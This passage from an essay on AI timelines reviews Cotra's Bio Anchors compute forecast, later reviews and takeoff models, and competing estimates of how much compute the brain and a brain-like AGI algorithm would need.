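For most of her anchors, the training compute then follows from a formula:

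training compute = *F* × *H* × *N*

Here *F* is the FLOP per subjective second, *H* is the number of subjective seconds in one data point, and *N* is the number of data points. Bigger models need more data, so Cotra set *N* = *K* × *P*^*α*, where *P* is the number of parameters, and *K* and *α* come from research on how data needs grow with model size. She put *α* at about 0.8. Existing networks have a fairly steady ratio of computation to parameters, and at that ratio a model with *F* = 10¹⁶ would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

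*H* is the hardest number to estimate. Cotra calls it the effective horizon length. It is roughly how much experience training has to go through before it can tell whether a change to the model was an improvement. When a model predicts the next word, the answer comes within about a second. A model learning to run a business might have to wait months to find out whether its decisions were good ones. Cotra considered everything from one second to several years plausible, so she split the range into short, medium and long horizons. With a horizon of one year, or 3 × 10⁷ seconds, and about one data point per parameter, the formula gives:

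10¹⁶ × (3 × 10⁷) × (3 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 10³⁸ FLOP

This matches her median for long horizons. Shorter horizons reduce the total roughly in proportion.

Her genome anchor uses the same formula with far fewer parameters, one for each of the 750 million bytes of information in human DNA. The lifetime and evolution anchors use the number of operations that brains performed instead of the formula.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
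|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training costs about what one brain computes by age 32, with a penalty for inefficiency | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, about half a minute per data point | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain speed, but as few parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, about nine hours per data point | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
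| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, about a year per data point | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training costs what all nervous systems computed on the way to humans | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | The methods of 2020 need even more | – | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's own judgement, and she expected others to disagree with them. She gave the lifetime anchor so little weight partly because, if 10²⁵ FLOP were enough, a company could have bought that much compute in 2020 for a modest sum and made a fortune. She therefore ruled out everything below 10²³ FLOP (the amount DeepMind had used to train its StarCraft player, AlphaStar) and discounted everything up to 10²⁷.

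### What evolution paid for

The lifetime figure starts from the 10²⁴ FLOP that a brain performs if it runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁹ seconds, about 32 years. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand for three reasons. First, AI systems already needed far more experience than people do. GPT-3 was trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar had played for 10,000 lifetimes. Second, babies may be born with some knowledge of faces, objects and language that a model has to learn. Third, Paul Christiano found that human products typically cost three to five orders of magnitude more to manufacture than their natural counterparts. Cotra then raised the median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP because of the market argument.

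For evolution, Cotra needed the amount of nervous-system computation going on at a typical moment in the past. Most of it seems to have taken place in very small animals. There are about 10²¹ nematodes, tiny worms, alive at any time, and she assumed that each performs about 10⁴ FLOP/s. So:

10²¹ worms × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The unadjusted lifetime figure and the evolution figure differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, and much of the disagreement over whether AGI will need enormous amounts of compute is about where the true requirement falls between them. The lifetime figure covers educating one brain that already knows how to learn, while the evolution figure mainly covers natural selection's search for a brain that could learn so much from so little. If researchers can design a good learner themselves, or if training on text happens to produce one, they will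 need only roughly the lifetime amount of compute. If the only way to get one is for a computer to search as blindly as evolution did, the requirement moves toward the evolution figure of 10⁴¹.

There is good evidence that at least some abilities require far less compute than evolution used. At 10²⁵ FLOP/s, evolution used as much compute in about a hundredth of a second as all of AlphaStar's training. If AI developers were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first animals with neurons. Cotra also points out that evolution was wasteful in ways an engineer could avoid. The food supply determined the size of animal populations, whether or not such large populations helped intelligence evolve, and animals with better genes often died by bad luck.

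But 10⁴¹ isn't a safe upper limit either, because Cotra counted only the computation inside nervous systems. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that rerunning evolution on a computer would also require simulating an environment for the animals, which would take far more computing than storing text or running an Atari game. How much more depends on how detailed the environment would have to be, which nobody knows.

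Cotra proposed a test of whether the ability to learn can be found with little compute. Mice have about as much DNA as people. If the size of the genome determines how much compute it takes to find a good learner, as the genome anchor assumes, then researchers in 2020 could have spent about $2.25 million to train a mouse-sized model that picks up a new video game as quickly as a person. Researchers had tried to build systems that learn new games within minutes, and none had succeeded. Cotra took their failure as substantial evidence against the genome anchor. It is stronger evidence that the methods of 2020 couldn't find such a learner than that no such learner exists. A new idea that made the genome anchor work would be the low-compute breakthrough that some doubters of LLMs expect.

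Models trained since then have begun to test the lower anchors. Training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 500 times Cotra's estimate for a human lifetime. If algorithms improved threefold a year over the five years before its release, training an equally good model with 2020 methods would have taken about 10²⁹ FLOP. This is ten times the median of the lifetime anchor, and AI has not yet had an effect close to that of the Industrial Revolution. So the lifetime anchor's central value was probably too low, although Cotra had given it a long upper tail. The median for short horizons is another hundred times higher, so models haven't yet used enough compute to test that anchor fairly.

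### From compute to a date

To turn her FLOP estimates into dates, Cotra projected how fast the compute requirement would fall and how fast affordable compute would rise. She expected better algorithms to halve the requirement every two to three years. According to Epoch AI, she also assumed that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. She assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. The result was an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052.

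Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten reviewed the forecast in 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He thinks Cotra was right about most of the difficult things. Progress came mainly from compute, and she roughly predicted the boom in data centres. But she and Tom Davidson, who later extended her model, expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the error was in algorithmic progress, which ran at about threefold a year, while Cotra had assumed an improvement of around 30%. She had based her estimate mainly on one study of image classifiers, and had said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of the model's other three main components.

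The growth rate makes an enormous difference. Suppose that effective compute started at GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP in mid-2020 and then grew at a constant rate. It would reach the median of each anchor in these years:

| Anchor | At 3.6-fold a year | At 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2028 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 2034 | 2027 |
| Genome | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2040 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2046 | 2034 |
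| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

Cotra's own dates were later than the middle column because she expected growth to slow. The last rows of the right-hand column are too early for the same reason. Even if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a training run that matched the evolution anchor in 2037 would need almost 10³³ FLOP of physical compute, over 100,000 times what Colossus 2 could perform in a hundred days.

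Alexander considers the medium-horizon anchor the most plausible, and notes that dropping all the others barely changes the forecast because the highest and lowest cancel out. Critics have objected that this balance is no reason to trust the middle anchor if the same way of thinking also produced an anchor based almost entirely on worms.

He also argues that the short-horizon anchor is already ruled out, since AI systems can do tasks that take people seconds and are now working through tasks that take hours. This seems to confuse two kinds of horizon. Cotra's is the time it takes for feedback to arrive during training, while the measurements Alexander cites are of how long a task takes a person. The short-horizon anchor could be right if skills learned from quick feedback carry over to long tasks. Models that spent most of their training predicting the next word can now complete some tasks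 that take people many hours, which if anything makes that anchor more likely to be right.

### How solid is 2030?

Unlike Cotra's model, Davidson's 2023 model accounts for AI speeding up AI research before it can do everything. As effective compute rises, AI can do a growing share of the tasks in the economy, including some in research on algorithms and chips. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an earlier post on Alexander's blog, reports that Davidson expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. Alexander says that accounting for AI's help with research moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

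Alexander writes that John Crox put the corrected growth rates into Davidson's model and got AGI in 2030. But Crox's review, *Takeoff speeds update*, starts from a date of 2040 for AI that could do every job people did in 2020, and makes two changes to the model. The first raises growth in effective compute from 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year, which on its own moves the date only to late 2034.

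Crox's other change was to cut the compute needed for full automation with 2022 algorithms from Davidson's 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³². He estimated that the best models of late 2024, at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, could already automate 2.5% of the work in AI research. He then counted up from that point, using Davidson's assumption that 1% and 100% automation are six orders of magnitude apart. This change alone gives a date of 2032, and both changes together give late 2028. The figure of 2030 is an average of three scenarios, with dates from 2026 to 2035.

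The estimate therefore depends heavily on the 2.5%, which Crox admits is "hard to ground empirically". In support, he cites a METR test in which the best models matched human researchers who had about four hours for each task, but such tests are tidier than real research. His conservative scenario starts from 1% and widens the remaining gap to eight orders of magnitude, which puts the requirement at 10³⁵. Together with much slower growth, this delays full automation until about 2035. His aggressive scenario has AI fully automating every task by the end of 2026, which is almost certainly wrong because the best models are still far from doing an employee's job.

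Crox's lower target shortens the wait by about nine years at the old growth rate but only three and a half at the new one. So the faster compute grows, the less it matters whether the brain-based estimates were right. This holds only while compute keeps growing at that pace. Crox expects energy to become a serious constraint on training runs at around 10²⁹ FLOP of physical compute, chip production and data at around 10³⁰, and communication inside data centres at around 10³¹. At threefold algorithmic progress, the medium-horizon anchor would need about 2 × 10²⁹ in 2031, just past the first of these limits. The long-horizon anchor would need about 2 × 10³¹ in 2034, beyond all of them. If AGI needs that much, the wait could be much longer than the table suggests.

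Bio Anchors has another weakness in its adjustment for inefficient algorithms. Cotra meant the adjustment to reflect the state of the field in 2020, but she based it partly on comparisons between human technology and nature, which would have come out much the same in other years. If she had written the report in 2012, she might well have chosen the same adjustment and arrived at the same requirement for 2012. Since she assumed that the requirement falls over time, her figure for 2020 would then have been much lower than the one she published.

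The objection is strongest against the tenfold penalty on the brain's speed. It is weaker against her estimates of how much data a model needs, because those drew on the AI systems of the time. But it means that correcting the growth rate after 2020 isn't enough, because the starting level could also be wrong by an unknown amount in either direction.

### Yudkowsky's argument about unknown methods

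Yudkowsky thinks no correction of this kind can fix a forecast based on biology. He argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about making AI, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. The first is easy to graph, but nobody has a graph of the other two. The requirement falls as knowledge grows, and AGI becomes possible once the available computing power meets it, but we can't work out from the brain when that will happen.

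Yudkowsky's best-known illustration is that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. We know that brains and chips use energy too differently for that prediction to make sense. Yudkowsky thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because we understand so little about how thinking works in either.

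Yudkowsky is also confident that a mind as capable as a human one could run on fewer operations per second than a brain usefully performs. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so the brain can get through only about a hundred steps in a row in the time it takes to recognise a face. It compensates by doing a vast number of things at once, but this doesn't speed up a calculation whose steps must follow in order. A fast chip can do such calculations quickly, and it can also do parallel work one step after another. He adds that general intelligence evolved recently, and that evolution rarely makes new and complicated things efficient. These arguments suggest that an AGI could need less compute than the brain, but they don't show that the first one will. Yudkowsky himself says that it could use more hardware than a human brain or less.

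The energy comparison is overstated. Scaling laws relate a neural network's error to its training compute, but no such relationship holds for electricity, because chips keep getting more efficient. Compute is therefore a much better guide to ability than watts are, but only within one family of methods. The evidence for this comes from experiments on neural networks, not brains, and it supports Cotra's decision to extrapolate compute more than it supports her choice of target. In his update, Crox likewise moved away from biology, replacing a target of the size that Cotra's anchors suggest with one based on what AI can already do. He still uses biology only through Davidson's six orders of magnitude, which rest partly on how animal behaviour changes with brain size.

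Cotra's report gives a partial answer, because she didn't claim that AGI would arrive by the route she described. According to Epoch AI, she thought her model underestimated the chance of transformative AI by later dates, since researchers would probably have found other ways to build it by then. Training one enormous model is an unusually brute-force approach, so the date at which it becomes affordable is a soft upper bound, and AGI would come sooner if somebody found a better method first. Reading the forecast this way requires believing only that a large enough run with known methods would work, not that brains and AI systems use computation alike.

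On this reading, Cotra and Yudkowsky agree that new paradigms shorten timelines. Yudkowsky expected AGI earlier than Bio Anchors forecast, partly because if deep learning were going to take until the 2050s, people would have decades to invent something better. Alexander credits him for this argument. Timelines could be shorter than Cotra's either because deep learning produced results quickly or because something replaced it, and Alexander thinks the first has happened. He sees one sharp change in the trends since 2020, when models that reason at length before answering arrived around 2024, but he doesn't think it was big enough to count as a new paradigm.

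Others count it as the kind of development Yudkowsky had in mind, since it brought perhaps two years' worth of progress without the usual increase in training compute. Cotra's model doesn't account for compute used when running a trained model. But the new method built on large pretrained models and did not make the old trends useless. It brought the date of AGI forward, but we can't learn much from it about how much compute a replacement for those models would need.

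The upper bound assumes that the methods of 2020 could produce AGI given enough compute. Cotra put about 80% on their being enough with the compute of the long-horizon anchor or less. If they are, a new method that needs more compute can't delay AGI, because developers would carry on with the old one. But for people who think that LLMs and their relatives will never reach AGI at any affordable scale, the date depends on when a new idea comes and how much compute it needs, and Bio Anchors puts no limit on either.

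### A trillion times more compute

In a 2021 LessWrong essay, Daniel Kokotajlo proposed a way to find out which of these groups you belong to. If all the world's computers had become 10¹² times more powerful in 2020, what could researchers have built with only the knowledge they had then, and would any of it have been transformative?

Kokotajlo suggested several projects and thought it very likely that at least one would succeed. Researchers could train one gigantic network on the internet's text and a huge collection of video games. They could organise many copies of an enormous language model into something like a company. They could also scan a brain crudely and use training to fill in what the scan missed, or evolve artificial creatures in a simulated world.

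A trillion times GPT-3's training compute is 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP. In Cotra's table, the two anchors with medians above this carry 25% of the weight, and the possibility that no anchor is enough carries another 10%. Someone who is 90% sure that one of Kokotajlo's projects would work should therefore move much of that weight to lower figures, which makes their timeline shorter than Cotra's. They should also doubt that the first AGI will come from a successor that needs far more compute, because nobody would need a method that takes 10³⁸ FLOP if known methods could build AGI with 3 × 10³⁵.

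A sceptic about LLMs can reply that a language model made a trillion times larger is still a language model. That reply works against the first two projects but not against simulated evolution, since evolution has already produced human intelligence. However, Cotra's estimate for evolution is 10⁴¹ FLOP, over 300,000 times more than the imaginary computers would supply in a run of that size. The researchers would have to beat natural selection by at least that factor, and also simulate the creatures' world with little compute. AlphaStar's hundredth of a second suggests that they could do far better than that for some skills. It is much less clear whether they could for the ability to learn almost anything from a few examples, which many sceptics think today's models lack.

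By mid-2025 the largest training runs used about 1,700 times as much physical compute as GPT-3. Five years of algorithmic progress, at threefold a year, would multiply that by about 240. Together these gains already cover between five and six of Kokotajlo's twelve orders of magnitude.

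## Theoretical arguments for a cheaper or a costlier successor

Cotra used the human brain to guess how large a neural network would have to be. Steven Byrnes, who studies AI that would learn the way the brain does, thinks the brain shows that a much better learning algorithm exists, and he expects AGI to need very little compute once somebody finds it. Others have given reasons to expect a successor to need more compute than today's methods.

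### A better algorithm in the cortex

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) sets a high bar for AGI, which should be able to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. He believes LLMs will never manage this, but he doesn't argue for that belief in the essay. His argument about compute is for people who already suspect that AGI will need something other than LLMs.

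He starts with the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. He thinks the cortex is more or less a single learning algorithm that begins with random settings. Humans used the same brain design to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah. The instructions for building it fit in a small genome, and little evolution separates us from chimpanzees. He concludes that a fairly simple algorithm can produce general intelligence, and that nobody has worked it out yet. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the six layers do, but simulations based on these theories can't do anything useful.

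His next premise is that different learning algorithms perform differently with the same compute. Transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of language network, already differ in this way. He expects the brain's algorithm to differ from LLMs far more than these two differ from each other, so he thinks we can't learn anything about the brain's algorithm from the curves fitted to LLMs.

Finally, he guesses that one gaming graphics card could train an AGI from scratch and run it at human speed. He puts the training compute at a thousandth of that used for LLMs in 2022, meaning GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would be 2 × 10²² FLOP, less than a tenth of what GPT-3 took.

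The first two premises show only that a different algorithm could need less compute. Both would still be true if the brain's algorithm took 10³⁰ FLOP to train, so the argument depends on the estimate for the GPU.

### The calculation behind one graphics card

That estimate comes from an earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023), which starts from Carlsmith's count of the signals passing between neurons but uses lower numbers. Byrnes prefers 10¹⁴ synapses to 10¹⁵, because the larger figure seems to come from an unexplained number in a talk. He also thinks a typical synapse passes closer to 0.1 signals a second than 1. These rates give 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals a second in total. He allows 1 FLOP per signal, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, partly because of a model in which synapses do little more than simple logic. His upper limit is therefore 10¹⁴ FLOP/s,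 the same as Moravec's figure. An Nvidia RTX 4090, a top gaming card in 2023, performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

Byrnes considers this limit very conservative, because a program could use the brain's algorithm without simulating neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly far faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying them. He later added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 3-megahertz games console. Imitating it perfectly required a PC about a thousand times faster, but rougher imitations ran the same games on 25-megahertz PCs. He thinks the equivalent reduction in compute for the brain might be a hundredfold, a figure he gives "without justification".

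The argument so far concerns the computation needed to run an AGI. To estimate training, he points out that raising a child to be a 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times as much computation as the engineer's brain then performs in a year. Holden Karnofsky has put the same ratio for AI at several hundred million. If an artificial learner had the brain's ratio, the hardware needed to run it would also be enough to train it.

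Twenty years at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s comes to 6 × 10²² FLOP, three times the figure in the 2025 essay, so that figure already relies on some further reduction in compute. At the speed given for the RTX 4090, 2 × 10²² FLOP would take nearly eight years, although Byrnes says "many months". He expects researchers to use about ten H100 chips instead and finish in a couple of weeks. At peak speed, ten H100s would take a little over three weeks, which is roughly consistent with his estimate.

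The figures for the number of synapses and how often they pass signals are fairly standard neuroscience. Much of the rest depends on Byrnes's own view that the cortex is one general learning algorithm, that a signal is equivalent to about one FLOP, that a program can leave out most of the biological detail, and that evolution supplied no more fine-tuning than a small team could rediscover by trial and error. He says his guess is based largely on his opinions about what the brain computes.

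The low ratio of training to use may come from our short lives rather than from a better algorithm. Byrnes mentions Carl Shulman's suggestion that a human-sized brain would keep benefiting from learning for millions of years if people lived that long. Byrnes thinks this is probably part of the explanation but not most of it.

In 2023 he gave only a 75% chance that one RTX 4090 would be enough to run an AGI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann three years after the way to build one became widely known. The first such AGI could need much more compute. If he was wrong by a factor of a thousand or more, he thought the most likely reason was that researchers had missed an important principle and made up for it with brute force. At the time, the median forecast of 108 people on the website Metaculus was that running an AGI would take 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s five years after the first one.

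On the other hand, a successor may need less compute than the brain uses. Byrnes quotes a 2018 remark by Paul Christiano that a computation much smaller than an insect's brain can beat any human at chess, which had once seemed to use all of a person's intelligence. Christiano thought that science makes better use of the brain than chess does, but that nobody knows how much better.

### Will the first version be clumsy?

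A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* accepts that a new paradigm might replace LLMs but expects it to work first at enormous scale, because researchers will find a less efficient form of the algorithm before the efficient one. The commenter's example is a system that needs 1,000 times a human lifetime's compute to match top experts. The commenter expects somebody to automate much of AI research on a large cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

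Byrnes responds to this kind of objection by saying he can't see what would hold the new method back. He argues that once researchers understand the brain's algorithm in outline, they can take the missing tricks from 100,000 published neuroscience papers. He guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years. According to the comment, however, a thirty-page guide could explain how modern LLMs work, yet making them this good took many years of research.

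In terms of compute, the two sides are closer than they seem. If the brain runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, it performs 10²³ FLOP in a lifetime, so a method that started out a thousand times less efficient would need 10²⁶. That is a fifth of what xAI used for Grok 4. With Cotra's central estimate for the brain, the method would need 10²⁷ FLOP, which Colossus 2 could perform in about three weeks. The leading developers therefore already have enough compute for such a method.

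### The price of flexibility

Deep learning may need so much compute because it assumes so little about the problem. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a prediction problem that has 1,000 possible causes, of which only 10 matter. A model restricted to the right 10 reaches a certain accuracy after 15 observations, while one that includes all 1,000 needs 1,500. Adding a penalty for using many causes reduces this to 175, but it saves much less computation because the model still has to estimate the effects of all 1,000. A model built by an expert who identifies 9 of the 10 correctly improves quickly at first and then stops improving.

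They also estimate how training compute grows as a network improves. If the network must have more parameters than data points, compute grows at least with the square of the amount of data. Error falls at best with the square root of the amount of data, so halving it takes at least four times as much data and 16 times as much compute.

Real networks did worse. Across published image classifiers, compute grew with about the ninth power of performance, so halving the error took about 500 times as much. (The 95% interval ran from the seventh power to nearly the fourteenth.)

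If today's AI lacks a more general way of learning, this calculation is a reason to expect the missing piece to need more compute. But it describes how compute needs rise as one kind of model gets more accurate, and doesn't show how much compute another kind would need to begin with. One of its assumptions also fails for LLMs, since Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 37 tokens per parameter.

Thompson and colleagues instead concluded that the gap between the fourth power and the ninth left room for much more efficient methods, and that rising costs would soon force the field to look for them, possibly outside deep learning. They were wrong about the timing, because developers went on to use over a thousand times more compute than GPT-3 had needed. Their example still suggests asking how much a proposed successor assumes about the world. One that builds in correct assumptions, as those who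 want to add structured reasoning hope to do, should need less compute than deep learning, but it may stop improving on problems those assumptions don't cover. One that makes fewer assumptions will probably need more compute.

### Lessons that come rarely

Cotra's estimates rise steeply with the horizon length, because the longer a system waits for feedback, the more compute it uses for each piece of feedback. In pretraining, Llama 3.1 405B received feedback after every token, using about 2.4 × 10¹² FLOP each time. Suppose instead that a system runs a business for a year and then learns only whether it made a profit. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, each attempt would take 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, over a billion times as much. A million attempts would take six times the training compute of Grok 4.

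Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, make the related argument that faster computers don't speed up learning that depends on slow feedback from the real world. A cook learning to make soufflés, for example, has to bake and taste each one before starting the next. DeepMind's AlphaZero could play 44 million games in nine hours because a computer can simulate a board game perfectly, but nobody can simulate most jobs that well. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 40% chance that by 2043 developers would find a way for AGI to learn such jobs faster than people do.

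But people learn to run a company with far fewer than a million attempts. A founder who loses a customer can often find out why the same week, and she can learn much of what she needs to know from books and other people. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think Cotra's data requirements are far too high, because a brain learns from a single continuous lifetime. They also suggest ways around the time problem, including simulations, huge collections of recordings of people at work, and many copies of an AI that share what they learn. Byrnes expects faster chips and parallel experience to help make training more than a hundred times shorter than a human childhood.

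The argument is therefore strongest against methods that learn only from a final score. A method that could identify which of a year's decisions caused the result would need far fewer attempts, and many people who doubt LLMs think LLMs lack something like this ability.

### What evolution already paid for

Cotra raised her lifetime estimate partly because evolution had already shaped what a baby's brain can do. If AI developers have to repeat some of that work, the amount of computation a brain does during childhood is a poor guide to how much compute they will need.

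Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answer that the genome holds only billions of bits, many of them repetitive. They find it implausible that so little information could usefully contain the results of vastly more computation than a brain performs. Byrnes also thinks the innate part is small enough for a few programmers to work out.

This limits how much information evolution could have encoded, but not how hard that information was to find. A forgotten password fits on a scrap of paper and may still take more guesses than any computer could make. Byrnes himself explains why nobody has found the brain's algorithm by pointing out that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, may turn out to be short and elegant, though mathematicians have failed to find it for generations.

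So evolution's head start is mostly a reason to expect that finding a good design will take a lot of compute. It is a much weaker reason to expect the resulting system to need a lot of compute, because once somebody has found a good design, everyone else can copy it with almost no effort.

### The highest estimate for the brain

Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, wrote their paper for an Open Philanthropy contest. They estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, about a million times more than most of the estimates so far. They start with 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ and multiply by about 1,000 to account for the complexity of real neurons, since researchers in one experiment needed an artificial network of about 1,000 units to reproduce the behaviour of a single neuron from the cortex. They multiply by another 100 because a neuron can fire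 about 100 times a second and, in their view, computes whether to fire even when it stays silent.

Splitting each estimate into the same two factors shows where they part:

| | Byrnes | Carlsmith | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per second, all synapses | 10¹³–10¹⁴ | 10¹³–10¹⁵ | 10¹⁷–10¹⁸ |
| FLOP per step | 1 | 1–100 | 1,000 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10¹³–10¹⁴ | 10¹³–10¹⁷ | 10²⁰–10²¹ |

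Thirty years at the higher rate comes to about 10³⁰ FLOP. A second calculation, based on figures from the chip company Cerebras, gave 8 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Running one such AGI on 2023 hardware would cost an estimated $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour.

Most estimates are far lower because they count the compute needed to do a neuron's job, while the factor of 1,000 measures the compute needed to imitate a neuron in detail. This is the pocket-calculator problem again. The factor of 100 is also doubtful, because Carlsmith's count already includes every signal that reaches a neuron, whether or not the neuron then fires. The extra steps are moments when no signal arrives, and an efficient program could skip them.

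Two comparisons with software also help show how much compute the brain's work requires. If the whole brain performed 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the retina's share by volume would be 10¹⁵, a million times what Moravec's robot programs needed for much the same work. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B can write at the speed of human speech, about five tokens a second, with 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s. If a tenth of the brain handles language, as Byrnes assumes, that tenth would use 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, over two million times as much. The brain may use that much, but writing fluent text evidently doesn't require it.

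Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give an 80% chance that AGI will need between one ten-thousandth of their figure for the brain's computation and ten thousand times that figure. The bottom of that range is within a few orders of magnitude of Byrnes's estimate.

### A poor fit with today's chips

A brain-like method could need few operations and still run badly on the chips developers own. Jacob Cannell, who defended Moravec in the argument over Yudkowsky's essay, thinks training an AGI would take about 1,000 GPUs because of memory limits. A comment under Byrnes's 2023 post, apparently also by Cannell, explains the problem.

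Most possible connections between neurons in the brain don't exist, and most of those that do are silent at any moment. A GPU is fast only on large, full blocks of numbers, so it would spend nearly all its time multiplying by zero if it ran such a network. According to the comment, this would take an estimated 10¹⁷ FLOP/s instead of 10¹⁴.

Skipping the zeros leads to another bottleneck, memory bandwidth. A GPU has to fetch each parameter from memory before using it, and the RTX 4090 can fetch only about 10¹² bytes a second. That is enough for a chatbot with many users, because the chip fetches a parameter once and uses it for all of them. A single artificial brain would use each parameter only once per fetch. At one byte per operation, it would have to fetch 10¹⁴ bytes a second, which would take 100 cards.

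Byrnes replies that a program needn't store every synapse. In the visual cortex, he thinks, hundreds of thousands of small regions each learn to detect edges, while a program can learn this once and reuse it. He estimated that an adult brain holds at most 10 gigabytes of useful information, so one RTX 4090 graphics card could read all of it 100 times a second. Most of it is also dormant at any given moment, which is why people sometimes need their memories jogged. He later raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised 9,000 books. The card has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so 100 gigabytes wouldn't fit, but Byrnes says the change makes little difference to his conclusions.

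Cannell replies that compact storage requires extra computation, because a program may have to work through a whole compressed network to retrieve one fact. Byrnes doubts that the brain gains much by spreading its knowledge out. He estimates that GPT-3 does about ten times as much thinking per FLOP as the brain's language areas. The commenter reworked the numbers and found the two roughly equal.

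They also disagree about whether the cortex uses an undiscovered algorithm. The comment cites studies that compared brain recordings with language models, and concludes that the language areas perform mostly the same computation as an LLM on very different hardware. It estimates that those areas use 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP in a lifetime, 30 to 300 times less than GPT-3's training used, and attributes the difference to the brain working like a much larger model trained on much less data. Byrnes objects that two algorithms can learn similar features and still differ greatly in how many examples they need.

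Even if Cannell is right about the chips, 1,000 GPUs is tiny beside a data centre equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. The disagreement therefore has little bearing on whether a large company could build AGI, though it matters a great deal for whether a hobbyist could. Energy matters even less, since by Byrnes's calculation a chip using 1,000 times as much power as the brain would cost about $2 an hour to run.

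### Would anyone have noticed?

If a better method exists, selection may explain why nobody has found it. Researchers usually keep a method only if it beats the alternatives on the computers they have. Methods that win with little compute get adopted early, so those still undiscovered should tend to need more.

Frank Rosenblatt warned in 1960 that larger neural networks would soon need more computation than an ordinary computer could handle. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert described the limits of the small networks then in use and noted that extra layers might overcome them. According to Thompson and colleagues, researchers abandoned much of this work because computers were too weak. Deep networks were still too slow for large problems in 2009. Moving them to GPUs made them 5 to 15 times faster at first and over 35 times faster by 2012, when they began to win competitions.

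The more thoroughly researchers have searched for methods that need little compute, the more their failure to find one suggests that the missing method needs a lot. For example, assume that the two possibilities start out equally likely, and that researchers would by now have had an 80% chance of finding the method if it needs little compute and a 10% chance if it needs a lot. Since they haven't found it, the probability that it needs a lot of compute rises from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. If the 80% chance were only 20%, the probability would rise only to 53%.

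Byrnes gives examples of simple ideas that came late for no obvious technical reason, such as wheels on suitcases and a new shape of baseball bat that caught on in 2025. He concedes that such delays are rare when there is a lot of money to be made. AI companies have had that incentive to look for new methods, but they have put most of their effort into improving LLMs. A new method has to compete with systems that thousands of people have spent years refining, and he expects it to attract little attention until it can do something those systems can't. A new method could therefore go unnoticed whether it needs little compute or a lot.

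Selection can also hide a method that suits different hardware. If Cannell is right about GPUs, a sparse, brain-like network would do worse on them in a fair comparison even if it needed fewer operations. Researchers also judge a method by more than its current performance. They can test it at several small sizes to see whether it is catching up, which would reveal some compute-intensive methods well before anyone could afford to run them at full size.

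Where the argument works, it suggests that a successor would overtake LLMs only above some threshold of compute, not that it would need more compute than LLMs for the same results. Above the threshold, it would get better results than LLMs from the same compute. The threshold is also unlikely to be far away. As compute budgets grow, researchers pass the lower thresholds first, so the next method they notice will probably be one that was just out of reach. How soon they reach it depends on the size of an ordinary experiment. If that is a thousandth of a frontier run and both grow fivefold a year, ordinary experiments will reach the size of today's frontier runs in a little over four years.

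Selection for methods that work with available compute can explain the absence of a brain-like method only if the brain's learning takes more compute than researchers have had. By Byrnes's estimate, a lifetime of learning takes at most about 10²³ FLOP, and GPT-3's training used more than that in 2020. Thousands of research groups could now run an experiment of that size, so on this estimate they must lack the idea. If a lifetime takes 10³⁰ FLOP, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculate, nobody has yet had enough compute to try.

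## What past breakthroughs needed

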